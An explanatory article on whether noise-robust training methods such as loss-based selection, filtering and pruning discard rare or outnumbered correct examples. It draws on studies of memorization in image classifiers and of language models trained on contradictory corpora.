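# Do noise-robust training methods erase rare but correct knowledge from models?

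## What training loss can and cannot tell apart

Noise-robust training methods limit the harm of bad training data by dropping examples, giving them less weight or changing their labels. Developers need these methods because nobody can check a large dataset by hand. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (Li and Zhu, 2024) reports estimated error rates for four image collections from the web, from about 8% for photographs of easily confused animals to 38.5% for clothing pictures from online shops. Even the benchmarks researchers use to measure progress typically contain at least 5% wrong labels, according to *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth, 2025).

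Most of these methods go after whatever looks unusual. A correct example can look unusual too, because it is rare or because most sources contradict it. Whether trained models actually lose such knowledge is an empirical question, and the answer need not be the same for every family of method:

- Selection trains only on examples that look trustworthy, usually those the model already predicts well.
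- Correction keeps a suspect example but replaces its label with the one the model predicts.
- Deduplication removes copies and near-copies of documents from a corpus, the body of text on which a language model trains.
- Filtering uses a rule or a classifier to decide which web pages enter that corpus.
- Pruning means either training on a subset of the data chosen by a score, or deleting parameters from a trained model to make it smaller.
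- Aggregation merges several raters' judgements of one item into a single label, often by majority vote.

### Labels and loss

A training example pairs an input with an answer, called the label. In image classification, the input is a picture and the label is a category such as "lynx". A language model's training examples come from running text, where the input is the text so far and the label is the next token, a word or part of one. Label noise means that some labels are wrong.

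For each example, the model assigns a probability to every possible answer. The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the answer recorded in the data. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is that probability. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9, 0.7 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01. Each training step computes the gradient, which is the set of rates at which the loss changes with each of the model's parameters. It then moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction to the gradient, which lowers the loss. Training repeats this step many times.

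The loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the recorded answer, not on whether that answer is true. A high loss means that the model and the record disagree, and either can be wrong.

### Why common patterns come first

At each training step, the gradients of many examples add up. A thousand correctly labelled lynx photographs push the parameters in much the same direction, while scattered wrong labels push in inconsistent directions and partly cancel. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) uses this cancellation to explain why shared patterns dominate early training. A single correct picture of something unusual isn't cancelled in this way, but no similar examples reinforce it either. So the network fits common patterns early, and fits both rare correct examples and scattered wrong labels late.

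Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) provided the classic evidence in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They trained a network for one pass over the data from each of 100 random starting points. On real data, many examples were consistently classified correctly or consistently misclassified across these runs. On random noise, the examples differed much less in difficulty, as you would expect if the network had to learn each one separately. They concluded that networks "learn simple patterns first, before memorizing".

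Language models show something similar at scale. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens across more than a hundred training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. A typical token's loss stays high, drops over a short interval and then flattens out. The drop happens early for many tokens and late for progressively fewer, and it tends to happen sooner for frequent tokens. For some tokens, it still hasn't happened when training ends.

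Models tend to learn common patterns first, but there are exceptions. *LMEnt* (2025), a suite for tracing facts from training text into a model, confirms that language models recall frequent facts better. But over intervals of 20,000 training steps, it also recorded a model learning rare facts, with one to ten mentions (a gain of 8%), and forgetting some with more than a thousand (a loss of 5.2%). In *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, Sabatelli (2026) trained small networks on a smooth curve, the rule, with one displaced stretch, the exception. The networks moved most of the way towards the exception, slid back towards the rule, and then recovered. The slide was about 0.5, against a full displacement of 0.8, when exceptions made up 2.5% of the data, and it almost vanished when they made up 40%. One of the four curves showed no slide. Where the slide does occur, a filter that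 uses the loss from its lowest point will discard examples that the network was on its way to learning.

### How high loss came to mean error

*Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2021) explains how networks' tendency to learn patterns first can be used to clean data. If correct labels form the majority within each class, a network fits them before it fits the wrong ones, so an example with a small loss partway through training is probably labeled correctly. Training only on such examples is called small-loss selection. In Co-teaching, a well-known version, two networks pick small-loss examples for each other. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) still describes small-loss selection as widely adopted.

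Pellegrino and colleagues build the same idea into the loss. Their Piecewise-zero Loss is ordinary cross-entropy, except that it equals zero whenever the recorded answer's probability falls below a cutoff. Such an example stays in the dataset but has no effect on the parameters. With γ set to 1, their Blurry Loss, −p^γ log p, instead pushes the model away from any recorded answer whose probability p is below about 0.37. An untrained network gives low probabilities to nearly everything, so training has to begin with ordinary cross-entropy. For the Piecewise-zero Loss, one pass over the data worked best. One pass may well be enough to learn common patterns, but it gives the model little chance to learn rare ones. The benchmarks in these experiments could hardly reveal this problem because their classes were roughly equal in size.

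Xia and colleagues write that a large loss can indicate either a wrong label or a correct example from an underrepresented group. Sun and colleagues add that an example can also have a large loss simply because it is hard.

### Four sources of high loss

It helps to split the possibilities more finely, because they call for different treatment.

The first case is a plain *wrong label*, such as an ordinary house cat recorded as a lynx. The data contain many similar pictures labeled "cat", which push the model away from predicting "lynx".

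A *rare fact* is a correct claim that appears seldom and that little in the data contradicts, such as a minor composer's birthplace given on a single page. Its loss starts high because no other example teaches the answer, but the lack of conflicting examples means the loss can fall close to zero with enough repetition. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) used this difference to separate rare examples from mislabeled ones. They trained networks on half of a dataset until they fit every label, then continued on the other half alone. The networks soon forgot the wrong labels because the second half contained many similar examples with correct labels. They forgot rare examples slowly because little in the second half was related to them. When a network first learned an example was a much less reliable way to tell the two groups apart.

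This signal fails for an *outnumbered truth*, a correct claim that more of the data contradicts than supports. Suppose a corpus answers a question ten times, eight times with a popular mistake and twice correctly, and nothing else distinguishes the passages. The model that minimizes the average loss gives the truth a probability of 0.2 and the mistake 0.8. The losses are then 1.6 for the truth and 0.2 for the mistake, and further training will not change them. If the popular answer were the correct one, these numbers would not change. Small-loss selection assumes that correct labels are in the majority, which is false for an outnumbered truth. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) formally states the wider problem that, without further structural assumptions, noisy labels determine neither the true error rates nor the true distribution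 of each class.

Finally, *ambiguous items*, such as a blurred photograph or a remark that half of all readers take as an insult, have no single right answer. If careful annotators split evenly between two answers, the best prediction is 0.5 for each, and the loss stays at 0.7 whichever label the dataset records. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) notes that label noise and this inherent randomness are "mathematically indistinguishable". Replacing such a label with the majority's choice lowers the loss without correcting any error.

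### A filter at work on 10,000 examples

In a hypothetical case, a dataset has 10,000 examples, of which 500 are wrong, 300 are rare and correct, and 9,200 are common and correct. The loss-based filter in this case removes 90% of the wrong examples, 70% of the rare ones and 2% of the common ones.

| Group | Before | Removed | Left | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 500 | 450 | 50 | 5% | 0.5% |
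| Rare and correct | 300 | 210 | 90 | 3% | 1.0% |
| Common and correct | 9,200 | 184 | 9,016 | 92% | 98.5% |
| All | 10,000 | 844 | 9,156 | 100% | 100% |

This filter is very good by the usual measure, since it cuts the error rate to about a tenth of what it was. But only 450 of the 844 examples it discarded, or 53%, were wrong. More than half of the correct examples it discarded came from a group that made up 3% of the data before filtering and about 1% after.

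*Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (Forouzesh and Thiran, 2023) reports a removal rate for rare examples even higher than the invented filter's 70%. The experiment used a set of small photographs in 200 classes, with some classes shrunk to a sixteenth of the size of the largest and wrong labels added until they made up 20% of the data. Dropping the half of the data with the higher loss removed 69% of the wrong labels but kept only 3% of the correct images from the smallest classes. A less aggressive cut on the same loss removed 43% of those images and only 10% of the wrong labels. The median cut kept more of the images that were hard for other reasons, 38% when their class was varied and 46% when they lay close to the boundary with another class. These datasets are artificial and a median cut is crude, but the results make the invented filter's removal rate plausible.

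The damage is easy to miss because rare items barely affect average accuracy. Suppose the test set has the same mix as the correct data, with 300 rare items in 9,500, or 3.2%. Suppose also that cleaner labels raise accuracy on common items from 94% to 95.5%, while accuracy on rare items halves from 60% to 30%. Average accuracy would still rise, from 92.9% to 93.4%. Even if the model failed on every rare item, the average would drop by only 1.9 points, and a gain of about 2 points on common items would offset that. *Beyond Small-Loss* (Li and Wang, 2026) reports a real case in which a skin-lesion classifier had 68% overall accuracy but recognized no cases of three rarer diagnoses.

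Errors on rare classes count for more in a test that gives every class equal weight. On such a test, Forouzesh and Thiran's model scored 31.1% when trained after the gentler cut and 25.8% after the harsher one, even though the gentler cut left a larger share of wrong labels in the training data (19% against 12%). Part of that gap must come from the amount of data, since the gentler cut left nearly twice as many images. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) compared language models trained on the same text. Most did about equally well on frequent facts but differed notably on infrequent ones, so a quiz on well-known facts would miss most of the difference.

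3% is a modest figure for the share of rare examples. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, by which the k-th most common word appears in proportion to 1/k. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) cites the argument that this decline is slow enough for most samples to come from the tail. One theory holds that models must memorize single examples to perform well because data has such a long tail, in which many kinds of example each appear only a few times but together make up a large share.

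### The same point in Bayes' terms

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence, explains when a score can do the job. For an example with score s,

P(wrong | s) / P(rare | s) = [P(s | wrong) / P(s | rare)] × [P(wrong) / P(rare)].

The last factor is the ratio of wrong to rare examples in the data. The score affects only the factor before it, the likelihood ratio. In the invented case, the data start with 5 wrong examples for every 3 rare ones. The filter removes 90% of the wrong examples and 70% of the rare ones, a likelihood ratio of 9 to 7, so it discards 15 wrong examples for every 7 rare ones. For wrong against common examples, its likelihood ratio is 45. The filter is therefore much better at separating wrong examples from common ones than from rare ones, and a single figure for its quality would combine these two abilities.

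A filter can therefore separate mislabeled examples from rare, correct ones only if its score is distributed differently in the two groups. If the distributions are the same, the likelihood ratio is 1 everywhere, and a stricter cutoff removes more of both. The ratio can also fall below 1. Forouzesh and Thiran's stricter cutoff removed 69% of the wrong labels and 97% of the small-class images, so being discarded was, if anything, evidence that an example came from the small class rather than being mislabeled.

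The overlap between the loss distributions depends on the model as well as the data. Li and Wang used a large network to turn images into fixed descriptions and trained only a small classifier on top. They compared the losses of wrong labels with those of all correct labels, rare and common together, and found that the distributions overlapped by 53% to 61%. At 61% overlap, the share of wrong labels that a loss cutoff removes can exceed the share of correct labels it removes by at most 39 percentage points. Li and Wang put the usual overlap at 20–30% when part of the large network is trained too.

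### Three meanings of "erased"

A model may still learn a fact that a filter discards, because another page may carry the same information. "Erased" can mean that the fact is gone from the data, that it is in the data but the model has not learned it, or that the model has learned it but fails to produce it when asked. The second case includes examples whose loss Piecewise-zero sets to zero and examples the model sees too rarely to fit.

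*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates facts a model has not stored from facts it has stored but cannot recall. The test used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counted as having stored a fact if, given the original passage up to the answer, it could complete the sentence or answer a question placed there. To count as *knowing* the fact, it also had to answer four questions without the passage, in two phrasings and in both directions (which band first played at this club, and at which club did this band first play). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% without reasoning step by step before answering. Storage rates for well-known and obscure facts differed by a few percentage points, while recall rates often differed by more than 25. When models reasoned first, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they had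 stored but could not produce directly.

So a wrong answer to a question about an obscure fact is weak evidence that training removed it. To show that a filter was responsible, a study has to compare models trained with and without the discarded examples, and preferably ask each question in more than one way. The high storage figures don't rule out that filters remove knowledge, because developers are likely to favour Wikipedia when they assemble training data, and a fact that appeared only on one obscure page may never have reached the model.

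## Image classifiers trained without their memorized examples

The most direct comparison of models trained with and without particular examples comes from image classification. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained thousands of networks on random subsets of three standard image datasets to find out what individual images contribute. They were testing Feldman's theory, published the year before, that a learner needs to memorize the unusual examples in long-tailed data, even though some of them are junk.

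### Why one example can be worth memorizing

Image classifiers typically fit 95–100% of their training labels, including wrong ones, but often classify only 50–80% of new images correctly. Textbook theory treats this as a fault. It holds that a well-tuned model should not fit isolated, unusual examples, because doing so makes the model more complex and doesn't seem to help it classify other images.

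Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why it can be a mistake not to memorize rare examples. The theory treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, each with a single label. The class "bird", for example, includes different species, seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and most are rare, but the learner has no way to identify which are which, and it can't reliably guess the label of a subpopulation it has never seen. A subpopulation needn't match a named category. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) similarly defines the tail by atypicality rather than frequency alone, so an oddly drawn 3 belongs to the tail even though 3s are common.

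Suppose a training set has 50,000 images and one of them resembles nothing else in the set. It might come from a group that makes up 1 in 50,000 of all images. Learning its label will then help with about one in every 50,000 new images, and the gains from many such examples add up. Or it might come from a group that makes up one image in billions. Any one such group is very unlikely to appear in the training set, but if there are enough of them, some will. A learner can't tell from one example which kind of group it came from, so it can only be sure of fitting the useful singletons (examples whose group appears once) if it also fits those from the far rarer groups.

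Feldman turns this into a lower bound on the error of any learner:

error ≥ best achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the learner gets wrong),

where τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

Here n is the number of training examples, α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and E is the average over the possible frequencies. The chance that a subpopulation with frequency α appears exactly once in n draws is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared once. The proof uses the fact that a learner with the wrong label for a subpopulation errs on all new data from it, and τ₁ is the expected share of new data this affects. In this model, labels carry no information about frequency, so they can't improve the estimate.

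For 50,000 examples from 50,000 groups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are singletons. Getting all 8,500 singletons wrong would add 8 percentage points to the error rate. With ten equally likely classes, guessing would get a tenth of them right, so the increase would be about 7 points, on top of an unavoidable error of about 15%.

Feldman's bound depends on how often each group appears in the data. If every group were either common or extremely rare, with none near a frequency of 1/n, Feldman shows that ignoring the singletons would add almost no error. When a group's images are similar rather than identical, the bound also requires that fitting one image changes the model's answers for the others. The weaker this effect is, the less error ignoring the singletons adds.

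### Wrong labels among the singletons

A singleton's label may be wrong. Feldman's extension to label noise multiplies the added error from not fitting a singleton by a margin, which is the probability that the recorded label is right minus the probability of the next most likely label. Suppose an annotator replaces 40% of labels with one of ten classes drawn at random. A recorded label is then right 64% of the time (the random draw sometimes hits the correct class), and each alternative has a probability of 4%, so the margin is 0.6. The best policy is still to fit every singleton, even though 36% of the labels are wrong, because nothing in the dataset shows which ones.

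When a wrong label is in a large group, however, the model can learn the correct answer from the other examples, so memorizing the wrong label is unnecessary and can do harm.

"Indistinguishable" here means that the examples cannot be told apart using the dataset alone. An ornithologist could easily sort the birds, and more data would also help. *APEX* (2026), which introduces a method for probing networks by disturbing their internal activity, repeats a distinction between atypical but valid examples, for which more data would reduce the model's uncertainty, and noisy examples, for which it would not.

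### Scoring memorization and influence

To test the theory, researchers need to know which examples a network has memorized. Feldman's memorization score for example i in a training set S is

mem(i) = Pr[a model trained on S gives example i its recorded label] − Pr[a model trained on S without i does so].

The probabilities are over the randomness in training, such as the starting parameters. A score near 0 usually means that the network can learn the label from the rest of the data. A score near 1 means that the network predicts the recorded label only because it was trained on that example. An example with a wrong label also gets a high score if the network has memorized that label.

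The influence of training example i on test example j is how much more likely the model is to classify j correctly when its training data includes i than when it doesn't. A useful memorized example should have high influence on at least one test example.

Computing these scores directly would mean retraining many times without each example, which adds up to millions of training runs for a set of 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data, using 4,000 networks for each of the smaller collections and 2,000 for the largest. With 4,000 networks, each image is in the training data of about 2,800 and missing from that of about 1,200. If 95% of the 2,800 and 20% of the 1,200 classify it correctly, its score is 0.75. They used the same networks to score every other image and to estimate the influence of every training image on every test image. Under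 the error bound they prove, the typical error of a score is at most about 0.035 with 4,000 networks and 0.05 with 2,000.

A rare picture with a near-copy in the training set can get a low memorization score, because the model can learn the label from the copy when the picture is left out of training. A low score therefore doesn't prove that an example is typical. *SoK*, a survey of memorization research (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023), relays an argument that this effect of near-copies makes the score better suited to finding examples that really are rare.

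The score also lets Feldman calculate which populations lose accuracy when a method limits memorization. One example has ten classes, 5,000 subpopulations and a learner whose scores can't exceed 0.5. With 50,000 examples, the limit lowers accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. With 10,000 examples from an equally varied population, it lowers accuracy by 3.5 points. If a developer pools the two populations and applies one limit to both, the smaller population loses more than twice as much accuracy.

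### What the networks lost

Feldman and Zhang used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes). Memorization mattered little on MNIST, where the images vary less and each class has many examples. About 18,100 of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images scored above 0.25 for memorization, and about 32% of the ImageNet images scored 0.3 or more.

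Retraining without that 32% of ImageNet lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 for removing a random 32%. So the memorized images contributed more to accuracy than average images, despite the junk among them, presumably because most randomly chosen images are easy and have many substitutes. But the difference is only 0.8 points, and a 3.4-point loss is small for removing a third of the data. It is also well below the 7 points in Feldman's Zipf example, where the learner can only guess at the groups it fails to fit. A real network can often infer an unusual picture's label from partly similar ones.

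A better test of the theory is whether individual training images help models classify particular new images. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised the chance of classifying the test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
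| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test images depended on a single training image, as the theory predicts for groups that appear once. Feldman and Zhang then removed all the CIFAR-100 training images in these pairs, which make up at most 2% of the training set. Average accuracy over 100 runs fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 affected test images, it fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. A filter that deleted those training images would have removed knowledge that the remaining data did not replace.

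The CIFAR-100 result looks stronger than it is for two reasons. Feldman and Zhang chose the training images for their effect on this test set, so removing them would probably lower accuracy less on a new one. Also, pairs of training and test images with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which CIFAR-100 contains in large numbers. Recognizing a second photograph of the same scene is much easier than recognizing a new member of a rare group. However, more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs showed visually similar images from different sources.

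### How much of the memorized set is junk

Feldman and Zhang inspected memorized images and found a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled ones, but they didn't report the proportions. Pellegrino and colleagues give an error rate of at least 5% for typical benchmarks. If 5% of ImageNet's labels are wrong and the networks memorize every one of them, then as a rough estimate, wrong labels make up about a sixth of the memorized images. The rest have acceptable labels, but not all of them are useful, because some show nothing recognizable.

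The pairs give another rough indication of how many memorized images are useful. At most 1,015 of CIFAR-100's 18,100 memorized images, or 6%, had high influence on a test image. But the test set has only 10,000 images, so a group that makes up 1 in 50,000 images has just an 18% chance of appearing in it. The count would therefore be consistent with about a third of the memorized images being useful, or more if many of them help by less than the 15-point threshold.

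Some of the unhelpful examples can be separated out. Maini and colleagues found that networks quickly forgot wrong labels when they continued training on fresh data. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, discarding the examples forgotten soonest improved accuracy when the data contained wrong labels, and otherwise reduced it less than random removal did. Discarding the examples learned last, which is close to what small-loss selection does, reduced accuracy more than random removal did.

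This doesn't contradict Feldman's result. In Maini and colleagues' simplified mathematical model, the wrong labels all belong to well-populated groups. A mislabelled singleton has no correctly labelled neighbours in the fresh data, so the method has no basis for detecting the error. The method also did less well on CIFAR-100, which has far fewer images per class than CIFAR-10. Its AUC, the chance of ranking a randomly chosen wrong label as more suspect than a correct one, was 0.94 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100.

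### Suppressing memorization without removing images

Removing an image from the training set removes whatever it teaches about common patterns as well as its own label. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) kept all the images and tried to suppress memorization instead. They gave each ImageNet photograph one of 100,000 random labels and added a small output layer to predict that label from the network's internal description of the photograph. Because the labels are unrelated to the content, the layer can predict them only if the description identifies the individual image. It predicted the correct label for about 70% of the training set. Becker and colleagues then penalized the network for producing descriptions that made these predictions possible.

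On the full ImageNet, the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, which seems to contradict the theory. But it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 and didn't help on small subsets of ImageNet, even though networks memorize more when they have less data. Becker and colleagues suggest that when each class has plenty of images, the features that matter are the ones the images share, while with few images the shared features may be accidents of the sample. When they added wrong labels to ImageNet, the penalty helped substantially. On ImageNet-LT, where some classes have very few images, the network trained with the penalty could no longer correctly classify images from those classes.

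Even the accuracy gain on the full ImageNet is weak evidence against memorization. The penalty applied only to the last of the network's 12 layers, and memorization moved to earlier layers, increasing in several of them. When Becker and colleagues penalized all 12 layers, memorization fell throughout the network and the accuracy gain disappeared.

### The same test on text

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal experiment with a small language model on three tasks: judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions and answers by topic. On the film reviews, removing the 30% of training sentences with the highest memorization scores lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, while removing a random 30% lowered it by 0.70. Removing the examples with the highest scores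 also lowered accuracy more than random removal on the other two tasks.

The memorized examples were recognizably atypical. In the most memorized tenth of the negative reviews, 36% of the phrases were positive, compared with 23% in negative reviews overall. These reviews tended to praise something before condemning the film. In the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, one highly memorized example required knowing that an iPod is an mp3 player, a pair of terms that appeared only once in the training sample. Other memorized examples have doubtful labels. One sentence labeled positive credits the director with a menacing atmosphere but complains that the story delivers little more than flashing lights and a bump on the head.

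Zheng and Jiang computed their memorization scores with influence functions, which estimate from the shape of the loss how a trained model would change if one example had slightly less weight. Usynin and colleagues advise against this where retraining is feasible, because in deep networks the estimates correlate poorly with the effects of actually leaving examples out. The accuracy losses are more trustworthy, since Zheng and Jiang measured them by retraining the model five times for each condition after removing the examples. It is less certain that the sentences they removed were the most memorized ones.

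### Using a memorized example in a new combination

In Feldman's theory, memorizing an example helps a model predict new examples from the same group. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) shows that it can also help with combinations of features that never appeared in training. The paper proves this for a linear model, which predicts by adding up the contributions of separate features. If a rare feature appears once, alongside common features whose contributions the model has already learned, the model can find the rare feature's contribution by subtracting theirs from the total. It can then handle an input that combines several rare features, even if each appeared only once in training and never with the others.

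They also tested neural networks on sums of three handwritten digits. They took ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, gave each a value from 0 to 9, and included each exactly once in training. The test inputs contained two of these characters together. A network that processed the three images separately and added the results had a test loss of 0.18 when it memorized its training data. With strong weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that kept it from fully fitting the data, the loss was 2.87. A network that mixed the three images from the first layer had a loss of about 23 in both cases, so memorizing the rare characters didn't help without a design that could combine them.

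The test reused the same ten character images, so it measured recall and addition rather than recognition of new handwriting. Weight decay also affects more than memorization. Still, the experiment suggests that accuracy on similar test examples can understate the value of a discarded example. But if the single example of a rare feature has the wrong label, the model repeats the mistake in every combination that uses that feature, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that mislabelled tail examples can do harm.

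### When other data contradict the example

All this evidence concerns examples that the rest of the data does not explain. Feldman's argument for memorizing them assumes that the recorded label is more likely to be right than any other, given the rest of the dataset. This assumption fails for a correct example when more numerous incorrect examples contradict it.

Suppose a dataset contains five photographs of a rare bird, four labeled as a common lookalike and one labeled correctly. Judged from the dataset alone, the correct label looks like a mistake, because the other four photographs seem to show the right answer. Feldman says that memorization is unnecessary in such cases and may do harm. The worked example with random replacement labels does not help, because it assumes that errors scatter across the classes, and these four errors all agree.

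A network might still memorize the fifth photograph, since networks can fit even random labels. The photograph would then get a high memorization score, but a new photograph of the same bird would resemble four training images labeled with the wrong name and one labeled with the right name.

A minority answer is even harder for a model to retain from text. Each photograph is a distinct input, so a network can store its label separately, whereas a corpus can contain conflicting answers to the same question. None of the experiments above tests this, because their labels are categories rather than factual claims. Feldman has since studied facts in 2026 work on pruning them from training data.

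## Corpora in which the true answer is outnumbered

A filter causes a model to lose an outnumbered true answer only if the model would have learned that answer under ordinary training. The first question is therefore what a model learns from contradictory text without a filter.

The simplest expectation is that the model copies the proportions of answers in its corpus. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes the first stage of training as learning the distribution of language in a large corpus. With this kind of frequency matching, a true answer that appears in a fifth of the relevant passages gets a probability of 0.2.

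### One rival or many

When a model gives the true answer a probability of 0.2, how often users see that answer depends on the temperature and on the probabilities of the wrong answers. A language model draws each token from its probabilities, and the temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely one. At temperature 1, the model gives the true answer about a fifth of the time. At temperature 0, known as greedy decoding, it always picks the most likely token, so users always see the true answer if each wrong answer has a probability below 0.2, and never see it if one has more.

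*Transcendence* (2024) proves a simple version of this. A source answers correctly with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise picks at random from all possible answers. A model that has learned how often the source gives each answer will, at a low enough temperature, be right more often than the source. With ten possible answers and ρ = 0.9, the source is right 19% of the time (10% from knowledge and 9% by chance), and each wrong answer appears 9% of the time. Wrong answers together outnumber right ones by more than four to one, but the right answer is still the most common single answer, so sampling at a low temperature favors it.

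Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the idea on facts about invented people and places. Each simulated source knew 20% of the facts and made its own random errors about the rest. After training on text from 100 such sources, a small language model answered more than 80% of questions correctly with greedy decoding. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the sources. So the model seems to have learned little more than how often each answer appeared in the training text, and the true answer was the most common because the sources made different errors. Abreu and colleagues add that non-experts often share misconceptions, in which case the most common answer may well be wrong.

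### Measuring a preference for the truth

Training might also favour true answers more than their frequency alone would predict. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. The main corpus has 5,000 problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version, each incorrect solution contains a random error. In another, all the incorrect solutions to a given type of problem follow the same false rule, such as treating a(b + c) as ab + c.

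The usual test compares the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. This overstates any preference for the correct answer when errors can take many forms. In the main experiment, the average problem has 12 possible wrong answers. A model might learn that half of all solutions are wrong without learning which error goes with which problem. It would then give the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer about 0.04. The correct answer would be more probable in every comparison and hold 92% of the probability in each pair, even though the model had only copied the proportions of correct and wrong solutions.

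Krestnikov instead adds up the probabilities of every wrong answer the error generator could have produced:

aggregate share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong answers].

For the frequency-copying model, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5), or 50%. The result doesn't depend on the number of possible errors, or on whether the model spreads the 0.5 it gives to errors over all of them or puts it all on the one it saw.

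### Scattered errors and a consistent false rule

At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's aggregate share against scattered errors was 59.0%, and a second corpus with a different error generator gave 59.4%. This preference for the truth is only 9 points above frequency matching. On the same model, scoring the correct answer against only the one error in the corpus gives 77.6%, and the correct answer wins 87.4% of pairwise comparisons. Both figures overstate the excess over 50% by a factor of three to four.

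Smaller models showed no preference for the correct answer on the main corpus, where its share ranged from 18.6% to 44.1%. These shares are low partly because of how they are measured, since small models also put probability on answers that never appeared in training. When Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus with no errors, the correct answer's share was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million. On the second corpus, models with 12 million parameters already showed the preference.

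The preference for the correct answer disappeared when the false answers followed a consistent rule. The correct answer's share was 43.5% to 48.8%, depending on model size. The false answers were slightly shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to have higher probabilities, but the correct answer's share was still below half (46.7% to 49.3%) among answers of equal length. Krestnikov found the same in ordinary prose by changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo" in half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs. The models gave the original paragraph the higher score in 46–49% of pairs.

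The one exception was a rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution and left the later steps correct. With this rule, the correct answer had a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters, so consistency doesn't protect every false rule. Krestnikov has no explanation for the exception.

### When wrong answers are in the majority

In the experiments above, correct and incorrect solutions were equally common. Krestnikov also trained 86-million-parameter models on corpora with several scattered errors for each correct solution.

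| Scattered errors per problem | Share under frequency matching | Measured share | Measured share, answers of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 31.4% |

With four errors per problem, the correct answer held 36.1% of the probability, more than the 20% its frequency would predict, though wrong answers still held most of it. As the number of errors per problem increased, the correct answer's margin over this kind of baseline grew from 6 to 16 percentage points, or from 7 to 11 among answers of equal length. Since there were only two training runs for each ratio, Krestnikov concludes only that the preference for correct answers doesn't shrink as errors increase.

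When most of the solutions followed the same false rule, the model usually preferred the false answer. It did so in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the rule, in 85% when 70% did, and in 90% when 80% did. The pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one false answer. However, these figures come from the smallest model, with 3.5 million parameters, and they measure how often the false answer ranks first rather than how much probability it gets, so they can't be compared directly with the 36.1%. A model that matched the frequencies perfectly would always rank the more common answer first, so the 28% of pairs in which the true answer ranked first at a 40/60 split need not reflect any bias towards the truth.

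### Errors that a model can predict

In the first version of the study, Krestnikov attributed the preference for truth to compression, reasoning that one compact rule takes less space to store than many unrelated errors. The main evidence was that replacing one false rule with two, assigned to problems at random, raised the correct answer's pairwise win rate from 47% to 79%. Krestnikov withdraws this argument in the current version. The correct answer's aggregate share was 47.9% with one false rule and 47.8% with two, so the second rule had only split the wrong answers' probability between two answers. Making a single false rule more complicated, with up to 64 constants to store instead of one, didn't raise the aggregate share either. Krestnikov also withdraws the claims that consistent errors beat the truth at equal frequency and that the preference against scattered errors exists at every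 model size.

A further experiment points to predictability. Each problem had about 17 or 18 possible wrong answers, and Krestnikov always scored the correct answer against that same set. What varied was how the corpus chose which wrong answer to print. In models with 474 million parameters:

- With a random choice, the correct answer's share was 54.9%.
- When the last digit of one number in the problem determined the choice, the share fell to 43.4%.
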